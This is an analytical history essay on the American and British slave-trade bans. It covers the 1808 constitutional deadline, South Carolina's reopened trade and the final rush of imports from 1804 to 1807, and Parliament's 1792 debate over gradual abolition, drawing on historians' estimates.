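Madison may have written or sharpened his objection after the debate. *25 August* (Hazzard, 2019) summarises the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's case that the sheets of his notes containing it date from late 1789. They are on different paper from the earlier sheets, have fewer corrections and include long passages from the official journal. Her argument casts more doubt on the speech than on the votes.

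The delegates also argued about the tax on imported slaves. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that taxing people as imports treated them as property, and that so small a duty could only be meant to raise money. Madison also thought it wrong to admit in the Constitution "that there could be property in men". But two New England delegates said the tax was given in exchange for allowing imports for twenty years, and General Pinckney agreed. Congress never imposed the tax.

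### What people expected to happen in 1808

During the ratification debates, the Constitution's supporters gave northern and southern audiences nearly opposite accounts of the clause. James Wilson told the Pennsylvania convention that it laid the foundation for "banishing slavery out of this country". He also predicted that Congress would keep slaves out of the new states, as ConSource's *James Wilson in the Pennsylvania Convention* records. Robert Barnwell told the South Carolina convention that the trade would continue forever unless southerners themselves stopped it. He reasoned that northern shipowners made their living carrying southern crops and would not cut off the labour that grew them.

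Du Bois collects many of these speeches and pamphlets in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade to the United States of America*. Tench Coxe argued that a temporary exception amounted to an admission that the trade should end. In *The Federalist* no. 42, Madison regretted the delay but called the possibility of ending the trade after twenty years "a great point gained in favor of humanity." He also expected federal discouragement and the example of other states to reduce the trade before then.

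Critics disagreed just as widely. Joshua Atherton of New Hampshire complained that the clause made its supporters partners in the trade without guaranteeing that it would end in 1808. Rawlins Lowndes of South Carolina feared the reverse, that northerners would soon "tie up our hands". Mason, who refused to sign the Constitution, attacked it for allowing imports to continue without protecting the slave property Virginians already held. Only Rhode Island proposed an amendment against the trade, and its convention of seventy passed the amendment by a single vote.

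David Ramsay of South Carolina came closest to describing how planters might prepare for a ban. He thought Congress would probably never pass one. Even if it did, he argued, twenty more years of imports, births among the people already enslaved, and arrivals from northern states would supply enough workers to cultivate all the land in South Carolina. Planters who believed Ramsay and Barnwell had little reason to rush to import slaves, though both men were trying to win votes for the Constitution and may have sounded more confident than they were.

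### The states close their ports

Most states had already banned slave imports by 1787, and the rest did so over the next eleven years. The table covers the main slaveholding states and draws on delegates' statements at the Convention, Du Bois, and Butler (2018), in *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*.

| State | Position in August 1787 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Closed since 1778 | Ban strengthened |
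| Maryland | Closed | Ban extended to people from other states |
| North Carolina | Open, with a duty of £5 on each person from Africa | Duty repealed in 1790, ban passed in 1794 |
| South Carolina | Closed in March 1787 for three years | Ban replaced in 1788 and renewed until December 1803 |
| Georgia | Open | Ban passed in 1798 |

South Carolina passed its first ban mainly because legislators feared an economic collapse after a burst of post-war buying and speculation, not for moral reasons. They put it in an act on the recovery of debts. The ban covered enslaved people brought from neighbouring states as well as from overseas. In November 1788 the legislature judged its debt measures inadequate and extended the ban to January 1793, and it later renewed the ban repeatedly. According to Du Bois, the state closed the trade only for short periods because it swung between a glut and a shortage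 of enslaved workers.

Southern legislators strengthened the bans after the revolt in Saint-Domingue began in 1791, because they feared that people from the West Indies would bring the rebellion with them. They first kept out West Indians and then all imported slaves. The revolt therefore helped to close the market on the American mainland, although it had encouraged buying on St. Croix.

From 1798 until South Carolina reopened its trade in December 1803, no state allowed slave imports. Scholars disagree about how well these laws worked. Du Bois calls Georgia's ban "miserably enforced" and refers to a large illegal traffic by 1803. Officer and Williamson (2020) find in *The Antebellum Slave Trade* that state and federal bans were generally effective. Their finding covers the whole period from 1790 to 1860, so it is consistent with poor enforcement in one state.

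### How many people arrived

Imports did not surge in the years after the Constitution. The averages below come from yearly figures in Statista's *Estimated annual number of slaves who embarked on ships in Africa*, which uses SlaveVoyages data and counts only people who landed alive.

| Years | Average landed per year in mainland North America |
|---|---|
| 1760–1774 | 5,530 |
| 1783–1787 | 2,366 |
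| 1788–1794 | 918 |
| 1795–1797 | 3,022 |
| 1798–1803 | 923 |

About 21,000 enslaved people arrived between 1788 and 1803, or some 1,300 a year. That is well below the average for the previous five years, which included heavy buying by planters in 1784 and 1785, just after the war. Imports then collapsed to about 760 people a year in 1786 and 1787. The later average is a modest increase from that low, but less than a quarter of the level before the Revolution.

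These figures cover only voyages from Africa, so they omit captives brought from the Caribbean. McMillin (2004), in *The Final Victims*, uses American records to argue that earlier scholars undercounted slaving voyages after the Revolution. But even if the true number were double, imports from 1788 to 1803 would have averaged about 2,600 a year, less than half the rate of 1760 to 1774. Some of the arrivals after 1798, when every state had banned the trade, may have been in Spanish Florida, which the data include, and others were probably smuggled.

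Statista reports that 17.7 percent of the people shipped to the mainland over the whole history of the trade died on the way. At that rate, traders forced about 25,500 people onto ships to land the 21,000, and about 4,500 of them died at sea. McMillin thinks conditions probably worsened after the Revolution because voyages became longer.

### Georgia before its ban

Georgia is a better test of the 1808 date than South Carolina, because its planters could legally buy Africans for the first ten years after the Constitution. Traders landed more than 23,000 people at Savannah, the main port, on at least 300 voyages between 1750 and 1798, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day*. Most of those who arrived in the 1750s and early 1760s came by way of the Caribbean. Between 1784 and 1798, 78 percent came from West Africa, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Atlantic Slave Trade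 to Savannah*.

According to the encyclopedia, the voyage from West Africa to Savannah took four to six months. Officials held the survivors at a quarantine station on Tybee Island, where a physician inspected them for infectious disease. Anyone he judged infected stayed there, and those who died were buried at the island's western end.

Yearly totals for Georgia alone would be better evidence than the mainland figures. But Georgia was the only state where traders could legally land captives after North Carolina's ban of 1794, so it probably received many of the about 9,000 who reached the mainland between 1795 and 1797. Savannah's newspapers are consistent with this. Middle Passage Project's *Resources on the TransAtlantic Slave Trade in Savannah, Georgia* lists five newspaper items on the trade from 1789 to 1794 and 26 from 1796 to 1798, though the list is not a count of ships.

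The increase came too early for the 1808 date to be a likely cause. Arrivals stayed low for seven years after the Constitution, rose to 4,790 in 1796 and fell by more than half the next year, when 1808 was still a decade away. Cotton explains the timing better. The cotton gin, a machine that separates the fibre from the seeds, spread in the 1790s and made the crop very profitable. In *Slavery*, Engerman, Sutch and Wright link the whole final influx of Africans, from 1793 to 1807, to the rise of cotton exports. The closure of neighbouring ports may also have diverted ships to Savannah without increasing the number of people taken from Africa.

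If planters were hurrying to beat Georgia's own ban, imports should have peaked in 1797 or early 1798, but the figures peak in 1796. The newspaper items are most numerous in 1798, which fits such a rush better, but editors may have written more about the trade once the legislature had banned it.

### Why buyers waited

The buyer's calculation set out earlier makes buying twenty years ahead seem financially senseless. The table assumes a price of 100 today, interest at 8 percent and enough births to offset deaths. The last column also assumes an even chance that Congress never bans imports and the price stays at 100.

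| Bought at the start of | Price needed in 1808 if a ban is certain | Price needed after a ban if the chance is even |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 466 | 832 |
| 1793 | 317 | 534 |
| 1798 | 216 | 332 |
| 1803 | 147 | 194 |
| 1806 | 117 | 133 |

A planter in 1788 would therefore have needed to expect prices to rise more than eightfold after a ban. On a rice plantation where deaths exceeded births by 5 percent a year, he would have needed a price of 1,300 even if he were certain that Congress would act. He could avoid these costs by waiting, because the clause promised that Congress would not close the trade before 1808. British planters had no such promise after 1792. A planter in Georgia could be surprised only by a ban from his own state's legislature.

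American planters also depended less on imports than Caribbean ones. The census of 1790 counted nearly 698,000 enslaved people. Engerman and colleagues report that the enslaved population grew by slightly more than 2 percent a year in the half-century before the Civil War. At 2 percent, the population of 1790 would have grown by about 14,000 a year, more than ten times the average number of Africans landed annually. Officer and Williamson find that natural growth outweighed imports in every decade but one. Many buyers could therefore expect a domestic supply after a federal ban, and that supply would limit the rise in prices. This growth also makes it hard to accept Butler's suggestion that slavery might have died a slow, natural death if the states had kept their ports closed.

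State bans also held imports down, which weakens the American case as evidence about the effect of long notice. Planters in South Carolina, who had bought more Africans than those of any other mainland colony, could not legally buy any for most of the period, so the low imports there do not show what they would have done with open ports and a distant deadline. Georgia's low imports up to 1794 are more informative, though it was a smaller market.

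The distant date may have made the state bans easier to pass. South Carolina's legislators could close the trade during a debt crisis without giving it up for good, since they had until 1808 to reopen it. They reopened it in 1803, and Du Bois lists the approaching end of the trade among their reasons. ABC-CLIO's reference essay on the trade also places planters' efforts to stock up before a ban in the five years after 1802.

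Madison's warning about twenty years proved most accurate for the last eight, which General Pinckney had added. About 16,000 Africans landed on the mainland from 1788 to 1799, and about 71,500 from 1800 to 1807. Under the committee's date, Congress could have banned imports in 1800, when no state allowed them and few legislators would have had an open trade to defend. An earlier deadline might instead have led South Carolina to reopen its ports in the 1790s, but that rush would have come before the United States bought Louisiana in 1803 and opened a vast new territory to cotton. The long delay did little to encourage buying at first, but it prevented a federal ban until planters had much more land for enslaved people to work.

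## South Carolina's reopened trade, 1803 to 1807

On 17 December 1803 the South Carolina legislature voted to reopen the African slave trade immediately, almost seventeen years after first banning it. Every other state kept its ban, so for the next four years Charleston was the only port in the United States where traders could legally land captives from Africa. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the trade before 1 January 1808, so South Carolina's planters could probably buy from this market for only about four years.

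### Who wanted the trade reopened

Pressure for repeal came mainly from the upcountry, the inland part of the state where settlers had taken up cotton. Concannon Smith's *The Black Vomit in Charleston* cites estimates that the upcountry's population grew from 111,000 in 1790 to 167,000 in 1800, while the population of the coastal lowcountry hardly changed. Upcountry settlers could secretly get captives from Georgia until that state closed its trade in 1798. For most of the 1790s so few legislators supported reopening that the assembly did not take roll-call votes on it. By 1802 upcountry representatives thought they had enough influence to try again.

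Lowcountry rice planters had a financial reason to vote against reopening the trade. The price of rice was slipping, and cheap imports would reduce the value of the people they already held. Yet the repeal of the state's import ban passed. Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, argues that the state's politicians gave up immediate financial and electoral advantages for more distant benefits to the South. In his view, lowcountry leaders wanted to extend southern political power by building a lasting slave system in the territory the United States had just bought from France.

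The evidence for this argument is circumstantial. The legislature reopened the trade less than two weeks after passing a resolution celebrating the Louisiana Purchase. Concannon Smith finds Shugerman convincing but concedes that he has no direct evidence. The upcountry campaign was already under way in 1802, before France sold Louisiana in the spring of 1803, so the purchase cannot have started the push for repeal. It may, however, have won over the lowcountry votes that the upcountry needed.

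Some people on the coast also stood to profit directly. Cabot's *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?* describes Charleston merchants as eager to supply captives to Louisiana's planters. David Ramsay, who had told South Carolinians in the 1780s that Congress would probably never ban the trade, had put his wife's entire $25,000 inheritance into a canal linking the cotton districts to Charleston. He also owned seven thousand acres of cotton land in Georgia and was deep in debt. He gave a public speech praising Louisiana's agricultural potential.

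Enforcement of the old ban may also have contributed to its repeal, although there are two nearly opposite accounts of how. Southern defenders of the repeal in Congress, led by House Speaker Nathaniel Macon of North Carolina, called the earlier bans unenforceable. If they were right, South Carolina had merely legalised a trade it could not stop. But according to Monticello, research by the historian Andrew Fagal shows that President Jefferson's administration vigorously enforced the laws against the trade from 1801. It used an act of 1803 that made it a federal crime to break a state's ban, and it stepped up prosecutions that year. Fagal thinks this contributed to the repeal. Planters who had relied on smugglers would have wanted a legal supply once smuggling became riskier.

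Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, describes bitter disputes within South Carolina after the repeal over whether the trade should stay open, with debates in the state legislature as late as 1807. A planter in 1804 therefore could not count on four full years of legal imports, which gave him a reason to buy immediately.

### The ten-dollar tax

Northern newspapers condemned the repeal. Congress could not yet ban imports, so David Bard of Pennsylvania proposed taxing them at the maximum of ten dollars a person. In the debate, he called slavery itself "radically unjust", according to an excerpt from Cornell University Press.

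Representatives from the Lower South answered that South Carolina had acted within its rights and that the tax would single out one state to raise money. They won support from the Upper South and parts of New England, and Bard's motion failed. Several more proposals to stop or limit the imports failed over the next year and a half. Cabot attributes these failures to South Carolina's sovereign right to admit captives. That helps explain the votes, but the right was not a legal barrier to the tax, which the Constitution expressly allowed.

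The tax would probably not have reduced imports much. If a captive sold for $300 (an invented price), a ten-dollar tax would have added about 3 percent to the price, roughly what a planter paid in five months' interest at 8 percent. But traders probably landed 67,000 people over the four years, so the tax would have raised about $670,000.

### How many people arrived

On 1 January 1808 the *Charleston Courier* reported that the import of slaves from Africa "ceases this day" and printed yearly totals for the reopened trade, which Charleston City Paper reproduces. The table compares these totals with Statista's figures for all of mainland North America, which are based on SlaveVoyages data.

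| Year | *Charleston Courier* | Statista, all mainland ports |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 5,386 | 9,717 |
| 1805 | 6,790 | 10,917 |
| 1806 | 11,458 | 17,100 |
| 1807 | 15,676 | 28,892 |
| Total | 39,310 | 66,626 |

A customs return read to the Senate in 1820 also gave a total of about 39,000, so the newspaper probably took its numbers from the customs house. Historians who work from records of individual voyages find far more. Cabot reports McMillin's estimate of 67,000 for South Carolina alone. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Africans in Carolina* gives "some 70,000", and Concannon Smith gives about 75,000.

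Customs officers may have undercounted because they had no tax to collect and so had little reason to be careful. They may also have left out people who stayed on board in the harbour before sailing to another port. The 70,000 looks like a rounding of McMillin's figure. The 75,000 may include people who died at sea, since at the average death rate in SlaveVoyages, traders would have had to put about 75,800 people on ships to land 66,626. It could also include captives from the Caribbean, who aren't counted in the figures for voyages from Africa, but both explanations are guesses.

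The best-supported total is about 67,000. McMillin and Statista agree on this, but their figures may not be independent, because SlaveVoyages may be partly based on McMillin's list of voyages. Statista's figures also include a few arrivals at other mainland ports. The sources differ more for 1807. Cabot writes that nearly 33,000 people arrived in Charleston in the last year of legal imports, about 4,000 more than Statista gives for the whole mainland.

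These disagreements hardly affect the timing of the arrivals. In both columns of the table, arrivals roughly tripled between 1804 and 1807, and 69 percent of the captives arrived in the last two years. Even if customs officers missed two in five captives, they seem to have missed a similar share early and late in the period.

The surge was enormous by any of these counts. Statista's figures average nearly 16,700 people a year, three times the level of 1760 to 1774 and eighteen times that of 1798 to 1803. The second comparison may exaggerate the change. McMillin estimates that traders brought 170,000 people to the United States between 1783 and 1807, which leaves about 103,000, or 4,900 a year, for the period before South Carolina reopened its trade. Statista's data show only about a third as many for that period. Even by McMillin's estimate, annual arrivals more than tripled after the trade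 reopened.

Besides the 66,626 people landed, between 9,000 and 14,000 died at sea, depending on whether one uses the average death rate in SlaveVoyages or Statista's higher rate for voyages to the mainland. One ship, the American-registered *Fair American*, reached Charleston on 7 January 1807. It had taken 101 people from the Iles de Los, off present-day Guinea, and 13 of them died on the way, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Trafficking Ship “Fair American” Delivers 88 Enslaved Africans Into Charleston, South Carolina*. Butler (2018) notes in *Nearly 1,000 Cargos* that no narrative survives by anyone who made the passage from Africa to Charleston.

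### Who carried them and where they went

More than 400 ships arrived in Charleston during the reopened trade, according to Charleston City Paper. Nearly all ships that brought captives to the mainland after 1783 sailed under the British or American flag, according to ABC-CLIO. Charleston merchants played a small part at first but sponsored more than 90 slaving voyages in 1806 and 1807. One firm, Gardner and Phillips, outfitted at least 15 ships in 1807. Across 1806 and 1807, ships registered in Charleston did more slaving business than those of any other port in the world except Liverpool.

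Rhode Island merchants had also begun to speculate heavily when they heard about the Louisiana Purchase. Congress had banned Americans from carrying slaves to foreign countries in 1794 and strengthened the law in 1800, but Cabot finds that American slaving voyages to Cuba doubled between those two acts. Rhode Island merchants used allies in the local courts to avoid punishment. When officials put one captured ship up for auction, associates of its owners kidnapped the government's agent so that the owners could recover the ship.

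South Carolina's repeal gave these merchants a large market where they could sell captives legally. Some of the people they landed in Charleston would otherwise probably have been taken to Cuba. The increase in Charleston's imports therefore overstates how many additional people traders took from Africa.

Merchants shipped some captives on to New Orleans. A captain bound for that city could anchor beside a ship newly arrived from Africa, buy people on board and leave without taking them ashore. Concannon Smith explains that traders could then treat these captives as domestic cargo. This got around federal law, which barred foreign slave imports into the Territory of Orleans, the southern part of the Louisiana Purchase. In 1804 Congress also restricted bringing slaves into the territory from the rest of the country. Planters protested, and officials warned that the restrictions could turn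 them against their new government. In March 1805 Congress allowed settlers to bring in slaves from elsewhere in the United States.

Carolina cotton planters bought the large majority of the captives. Traders took others overland to Georgia. According to Cabot, about 2,000 reached the Orleans territory from Charleston by sea, close to 30 percent of all the enslaved people who entered the territory in the four years before the federal ban.

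### Why imports kept rising

Under the old ban, upcountry planters had spent years wanting more enslaved workers than they could legally buy. Such a backlog should produce a burst of buying when the ports open and a decline once planters have caught up. Imports followed that pattern after the Revolutionary War, when they collapsed after two years of heavy buying, although a debt crisis made the fall steeper. After 1803, imports instead rose every year, and more people arrived in 1807 than in 1805 and 1806 combined.

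Merchants needed time to fit out ships and send them to Africa, which would have spread the backlog over a longer period. South Carolina's colonial history also shows that a reopening can start a long boom even when no deadline is approaching. Butler describes how a prohibitive tax stopped legal imports from late 1765 until early 1769, and arrivals then reached record levels in the early 1770s. Held-back demand could therefore explain high imports throughout 1804 to 1807. But it doesn't explain a peak in the final year well, because planters had already bought tens of thousands of people by then.

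Smuggling can explain even less of the growth. If smugglers had secretly landed many people before the repeal, some of the increase in 1804 would only reflect traders reporting arrivals they would previously have hidden. But the trade was equally legal in 1804 and 1807, so this change in reporting cannot explain why arrivals tripled between those years.

Cotton explains why planters wanted so many workers. Without it, the upcountry would not have grown as it did, and merchants would have had far fewer buyers. Cotton had been spreading since the early 1790s, however. It could produce steady growth in imports, and perhaps a jump after a year of high prices, but it gave merchants no particular reason to hurry as the end of 1807 approached.

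The timing fits the Louisiana explanation somewhat better. By Statista's figures, imports grew by 12 percent in 1805 and by 57 percent in 1806, after Congress had opened Orleans to slaves from other parts of the country. But far too few people were sent there by sea to explain the rise. The 2,000 people shipped from Charleston were about 3 percent of those who landed. Even if every enslaved person who entered Orleans in those four years had come from Charleston, they would have made up only about a tenth of Charleston's imports.

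The purchase could still have raised imports indirectly. Merchants may have expected more sales in Louisiana than they made, and planters who intended to move west may have bought people first. Butler argues that the Mississippi Territory, which the United States acquired in 1798, and then Louisiana encouraged thousands of planters to go west and grow cotton. But Cabot found that most captives went to Carolina planters, which suggests that demand within the state mattered more while the port was open.

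### The Act of 1807 and the final rush

In December 1806 Jefferson told Congress that he looked forward to the time when it could ban the trade. Members debated a bill until mid-February. According to Morgan, they faced no significant pressure from abolitionists, and few dwelt on the cruelty of the trade. They argued mostly about practical measures. When one member proposed the death penalty for slave traders, Peter Early of Georgia objected that southerners "do not consider slavery as a crime". John Randolph of Virginia attacked a rule against moving slaves between states in small coastal ships as a "pretext of universal emancipation".

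Jefferson signed the bill on 2 March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed. Merchants had known that date for nearly twenty years, but now they knew that Congress would ban the trade then. They had ten months to complete their last voyages. In mid-1807 one Charleston merchant sent the instruction "Get as many slaves as you can", which Charleston City Paper quotes.

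The newspaper reports that more than 12,000 people passed through the port in the last three months of the legal trade, or over 4,000 a month. If Statista's total for 1807 is right, fewer than 1,900 a month arrived in the first nine months of the year. Subtracting 12,000 from the *Courier*'s lower total would leave fewer than 3,700 people for those nine months, so the 12,000 figure probably comes from a fuller count, such as McMillin's.

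Imports bunched toward the end of the period, as the earlier calculation for buyers predicts. With interest at 8 percent and enough births to offset deaths, a planter who bought in January 1804 needed slave prices to be at least 36 percent higher after the ban to break even. If he bought in January 1807, he needed a rise of 8 percent, and in October only about 2 percent. The Act made buying before the ban more attractive because he no longer had to consider the chance that Congress would do nothing.

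Merchants' behaviour in Africa also suggests they were in a hurry. So many ships reached the coast near the end that captains could not find enough of the young men who fetched the highest prices. Some ships returned half full, or with old and sick people whom the captains struggled to sell. In an ordinary boom, captains could have waited for another season, but not in 1807. The *Courier* reported ships lost to fire and explosion on the African coast. A captain also told the newspaper that in November the brig *Nancy* was lying at the Iles de Los with 94 captives on board and its whole crew dead.

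But Britain's ban also took effect that year, in May. Captains who had left Britain before then could still sell captives in Charleston until the end of December. Some of the final increase may therefore have come from British merchants sending out their last ships, regardless of what Congress did.

A rough estimate of the excess imports is 20,000 people. Imports rose by 12 percent in 1805. If they had continued to grow at that rate, about 26,000 people would have arrived in 1806 and 1807 instead of 46,000. At the average death rate in SlaveVoyages, about 2,750 other people died at sea on the voyages that brought the additional 20,000.

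This estimate could be too high, because it includes any growth due to cotton, Louisiana or the British ban. It could also be much too low, because planters who expected a federal ban had some reason to buy even in 1804, and legislators may have reopened the trade partly because it would soon end, as Du Bois thought. McMillin told Charleston City Paper that people saw these years as their last chance to import Africans. If South Carolina would have kept its own ban without the federal date, the deadline caused nearly all of the 67,000 landings. It is unlikely that the state would have done so, because upcountry cotton planters wanted captives anyway and had long campaigned to reopen the trade. But the date may well have persuaded some legislators that reopening it would have limited consequences.

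### Arrival in Charleston

Concannon Smith describes a colonial law that required ships from Africa to stop for at least ten days at Sullivan's Island, at the entrance to Charleston harbour. Officials then inspected them again at Fort Johnson and kept people with smallpox or another contagious disease in quarantine for longer. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative writes that many captives spent weeks in the quarantine buildings, known as pest houses. The number of people who landed on the island is uncertain.

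The Medical Society of South Carolina, with Ramsay as its president, urged the state in 1800 to relax these precautions for yellow fever, and in August 1802 it declared quarantine for the disease unnecessary. Ramsay believed that yellow fever arose locally and did not spread between people. His former teacher Benjamin Rush, the country's most famous physician, held a similar view. But Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Savannah tightened their rules in this period, and no other medical society in the country encouraged loosening them.

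Concannon Smith suspects that the doctors' interest in the slave trade influenced them, since shorter quarantines would let ships unload and leave sooner. He argues that they accepted an uncertain theory that suited them, not that they lied about the disease. Ramsay's investments make this plausible, but the society began its campaign in 1800, two years before the upcountry's serious attempt to reopen the trade, which makes the timing less suspicious.

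The theory was partly correct, because mosquitoes carry yellow fever and it does not pass directly from one person to another. But the mosquitoes cannot fly far, so keeping an infected ship away from the town did protect people on shore. Concannon Smith suggests that the society's advice may have seemed less reckless because many captives would move to another ship without landing. But few were shipped to New Orleans, so most survivors of the crossing must have come ashore in South Carolina, which weakens that defence.

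Until 1806, slave ships used at least ten wharves in Charleston. That year the city council ordered all slave ships to use Gadsden's Wharf, and they did so for the last 22 months of the trade, according to Soda Citizen's *International African American Museum Opens*. The wharf was 840 feet long and had room for six ships and up to 1,000 captives on land, according to the Preservation Society of Charleston. In the last three months of 1807, about 130 people arrived each day. At that rate, captives would have filled the space on land in about eight days unless merchants sold them or moved them elsewhere.

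Butler writes that traders packed more people into each ship in these years than ever before. That is hard to reconcile with the reports of half-empty ships. The average number landed was also fairly small, at fewer than 170 people per ship if more than 400 ships landed 67,000. But a small ship can be badly overcrowded with a hundred people on board, and conditions must have varied widely between voyages.

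### Captives held back from sale

Some merchants who met the deadline held people on ships or in warehouses, waiting for the ban to raise prices before selling them. In late 1807 a notice in the *Courier* called a meeting of everyone with an interest in the slave trade, without giving a reason. McMillin told Charleston City Paper that he found the notice suspicious because ships' arrival dates suggest that merchants were keeping captives off the market. If they agreed to do this together, none of them had to fear that a rival would sell first at a lower price.

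Merchants kept captives confined after the Atlantic crossing in order to sell them for more, and disease spread among those held. One observer reported about 700 deaths in three months, with carpenters making coffins every day.

These deaths also made waiting expensive for the merchants. Suppose they were holding 4,000 people, a number invented for this example, and 700 of them died. At 8 percent annual interest, the merchants would then have needed a price per person about 24 percent higher after three months to match what they could have earned by selling at the start. This leaves out the cost of food and guards, and the lower prices merchants would have received for people weakened by months of confinement.

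Some merchants may have kept captives in warehouses because they could not find buyers at their asking price, even if they had planned to sell straight away. More than 12,000 people had arrived in three months, and planters had already bought many thousands over the previous four years. The meeting makes a deliberate plan more likely, but a glut would have encouraged merchants to make one.

According to Butler, merchants still held several thousand captives when the ban began and did not sell them until the middle of 1808. By the end of the year the sales were over, and almost all of these people had gone west. The merchants evidently expected prices to rise, but their long wait suggests that the rise was slower or smaller than they had hoped. If prices had jumped in January, a merchant losing captives to disease would have had strong reason to sell then. Smuggling would have limited the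 increase slightly, since traders may have brought in about 10,000 people illegally over the next decade, according to *Slave Trade, African*. The planters' earlier purchases probably mattered more, because a planter who had bought enough workers in 1806 and 1807 did not need to pay a higher price in the spring of 1808.

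## Britain's debate over delay and its measures against a rush, 1792 to 1814

On 2 April 1792, seventeen days after the Danish king signed his edict, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the British slave trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, persuaded MPs to insert the word "gradually", by 193 votes to 125, according to Mullen. They passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85 at about six the next morning. British ships carried more captives than those of any other nation, so Britain's delay affected far more people than Denmark's.

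### The case for delay

Dundas said he had long shared Wilberforce's opinion of the trade and differed only on how to end it. The *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* (1792), a printed report of the speeches, gives his reasons. He argued that if Britain stopped at once, Dutch merchants could still ship captives to the West Indies, and British planters could buy them through a neutral port such as St. Eustatius. He also thought Parliament should treat planters and their creditors gently, because it had invited them to invest. A slower plan, he said, would let the islands raise more children and let planters learn from experience that they did not need imports.

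Dundas tried to calm the planters with an example from Scotland. Children who carried coal in some Scottish pits had been bound to the work for life, and people had predicted that the collieries would suffer if Parliament freed them. Dundas said that within a year of the change, nobody worried about it. The example reassured planters about abolition but was a poor argument for postponing it.

Henry Addington, the Speaker of the House, supported Dundas and suggested letting the trade run for another eight, ten or twelve years. He thought the islands had too few people to maintain their numbers without imports. He wanted a bounty on importing women, or a heavier duty on men, until the sexes were equal in number. His proposal was close to the Danish plan.

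Dundas made the same point more openly in 1795 when, according to Mullen, he told the Commons that planters needed time to import enough people to secure their future workforce. Higher imports before the end date were therefore part of what the gradualists wanted.

### The case against it

Charles James Fox, a leading opposition MP, compared moderation in the slave trade to murdering a family in moderation. He said a bounty on women would reward people for kidnapping them and killing their husbands or fathers to do so. He would rather have French or Dutch smugglers supply the islands than have Britain do it. He also asked why Parliament could not stop imports to the colonies if it supposedly had the power to regulate children's education there.

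Fox doubted that the gradualists would ever be ready to act. Wilberforce's motion did not mention a date, so anyone who wanted abolition could have voted for it and argued about timing later. Fox asked what would prevent Dundas's supporters from giving the same reasons for delay when the time came. After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, MPs had heard that some other measure would soon follow, but a year had passed without one.

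Wilberforce argued that imports kept conditions bad because planters could not safely give enslaved people legal protection while ships brought in new captives who had every reason to rebel. Colonial laws against cruelty did little, because courts would not hear evidence from enslaved witnesses. He added that cheap and easy purchases drew planters into debt. Edward Long, a historian of Jamaica who was not an abolitionist, had proposed a temporary import ban for that reason.

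William Pitt, the prime minister, sided with Wilberforce against Dundas, his close friend. Pitt argued that if the trade was unjust, that was a reason to stop it immediately. He had also calculated that births could sustain the islands' population, and Fox noted that no opponent had challenged his figures. When Dundas later produced a detailed plan, Pitt observed that its measures could equally be part of immediate abolition.

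Two days after the vote, the London abolition committee warned that the interval before the ban offered "a prospect of redoubled Cruelties and Ravages on the Coast of Africa".

The two sides' disagreement about smuggling depended on what planters would do with the extra time. Foreign captains could smuggle captives whether a ban began in 1792 or 1800. Delay would reduce smuggling only if planters wanted fewer captives by the end of it, which required births among enslaved people to catch up with deaths. The gradualists had little evidence that planters would use the time to close that gap unless someone forced them to.

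### An end date that never became law

On 23 April Dundas proposed ending the British trade on 1 January 1800. His twelve resolutions included several rules for the years before then. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each would have affected a rush.

| Proposed rule | Start | Likely effect on imports into British colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Only ships already in the slave trade may continue in it | 1 May 1792 | Stops merchants adding ships |
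| Limit on the tonnage leaving London, Liverpool and Bristol for Africa | 1 May 1793 | Limits the number of captives they can carry |
| No supply to foreign colonies | 1 May 1793 | Frees ships to supply British colonies |
| No more males than females on each ship | 1 May 1793 | Makes cargoes harder to assemble |
| Duty on each captive landed | 1797 | Makes late purchases dearer |

The first rule would have taken effect eight days after Dundas proposed it, too soon for merchants to fit out new ships. The duty would have begun three years before the deadline, when buying ahead was becoming affordable. But the ban on foreign sales could have added to a rush. Almost half of the previous year's traffic had gone to foreign colonies, so merchants who lost those customers would have had many more captives to offer British planters.

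Sir Edward Knatchbull moved to bring the end date forward to 1 January 1796, and the Commons agreed. Dundas then withdrew from the proceedings. He privately believed that planters and merchants would have accepted 1800, according to the diary of Bishop Beilby Porteus, an associate of Wilberforce. The historian David Brion Davis points out that the earlier date gave planters less time to stock their estates.

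The House of Lords never adopted either date. On 8 May the Lords voted 63 to 36 to hold their own inquiry, but they heard witnesses on only six days and stopped on 5 June without a vote. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Commons complained in 1804 that nobody had followed up the resolutions and that the trade had continued much as before.

Wilberforce tried to hold the Commons to the date it had set for ending the trade. In February 1795 MPs adjourned his motion by 78 votes to 61. In March 1796, more than two months after the trade was supposed to have ended, they rejected his bill by 74 votes to 70. Another supporter of immediate abolition later reminded the House that even Dundas, the statesman most anxious for delay, had asked to delay abolition only until 1800. African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011) reprints the speech.

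### Dundas's share in the delay

Mullen calculates that British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans from 1793 until the trade ended. He considers Dundas a "great delayer" whose actions had catastrophic consequences. In *Bad History* (2023), McCarthy objects that the Edinburgh plaque holds Dundas solely accountable for the results of a parliamentary vote. She treats whether he was an abolitionist as a separate question and leaves it aside in *Historians, Activists and Britain's Slave Trade Abolition Debate* (2023).

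The votes of April 1792 give some idea of what might have happened without Dundas. About 318 MPs voted on his amendment and 315 on the final motion. If the 85 who opposed any abolition all supported the amendment as the lesser evil, its other 108 supporters wanted abolition, but not yet. Wilberforce had 125 votes and needed about 35 of those 108 to pass his original motion.

He might have won them over, but contemporaries were doubtful. Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, thought his side would have had a Commons majority if Dundas had not introduced the "fatal word gradual". Wilberforce believed the Lords would have blocked any bill, so even a win in the Commons would probably not have ended the trade in 1792.

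Dundas bears more responsibility for the later delay. In 1794 he wrote to Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to keep the subject from coming up during the war with France. He spoke against the abolition bill of March 1796, which failed by four votes, and the historian Roger Anstey argues that he also mobilised Scottish MPs against it. From 1795 the government was buying enslaved men as soldiers for the West Indies, about 13,400 by 1808, so ministers had a military reason to keep the trade open. But even if the 1796 bill had passed the Commons, the Lords could have stopped it, as they stopped one in 1804.

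### What planters bought in the 1790s

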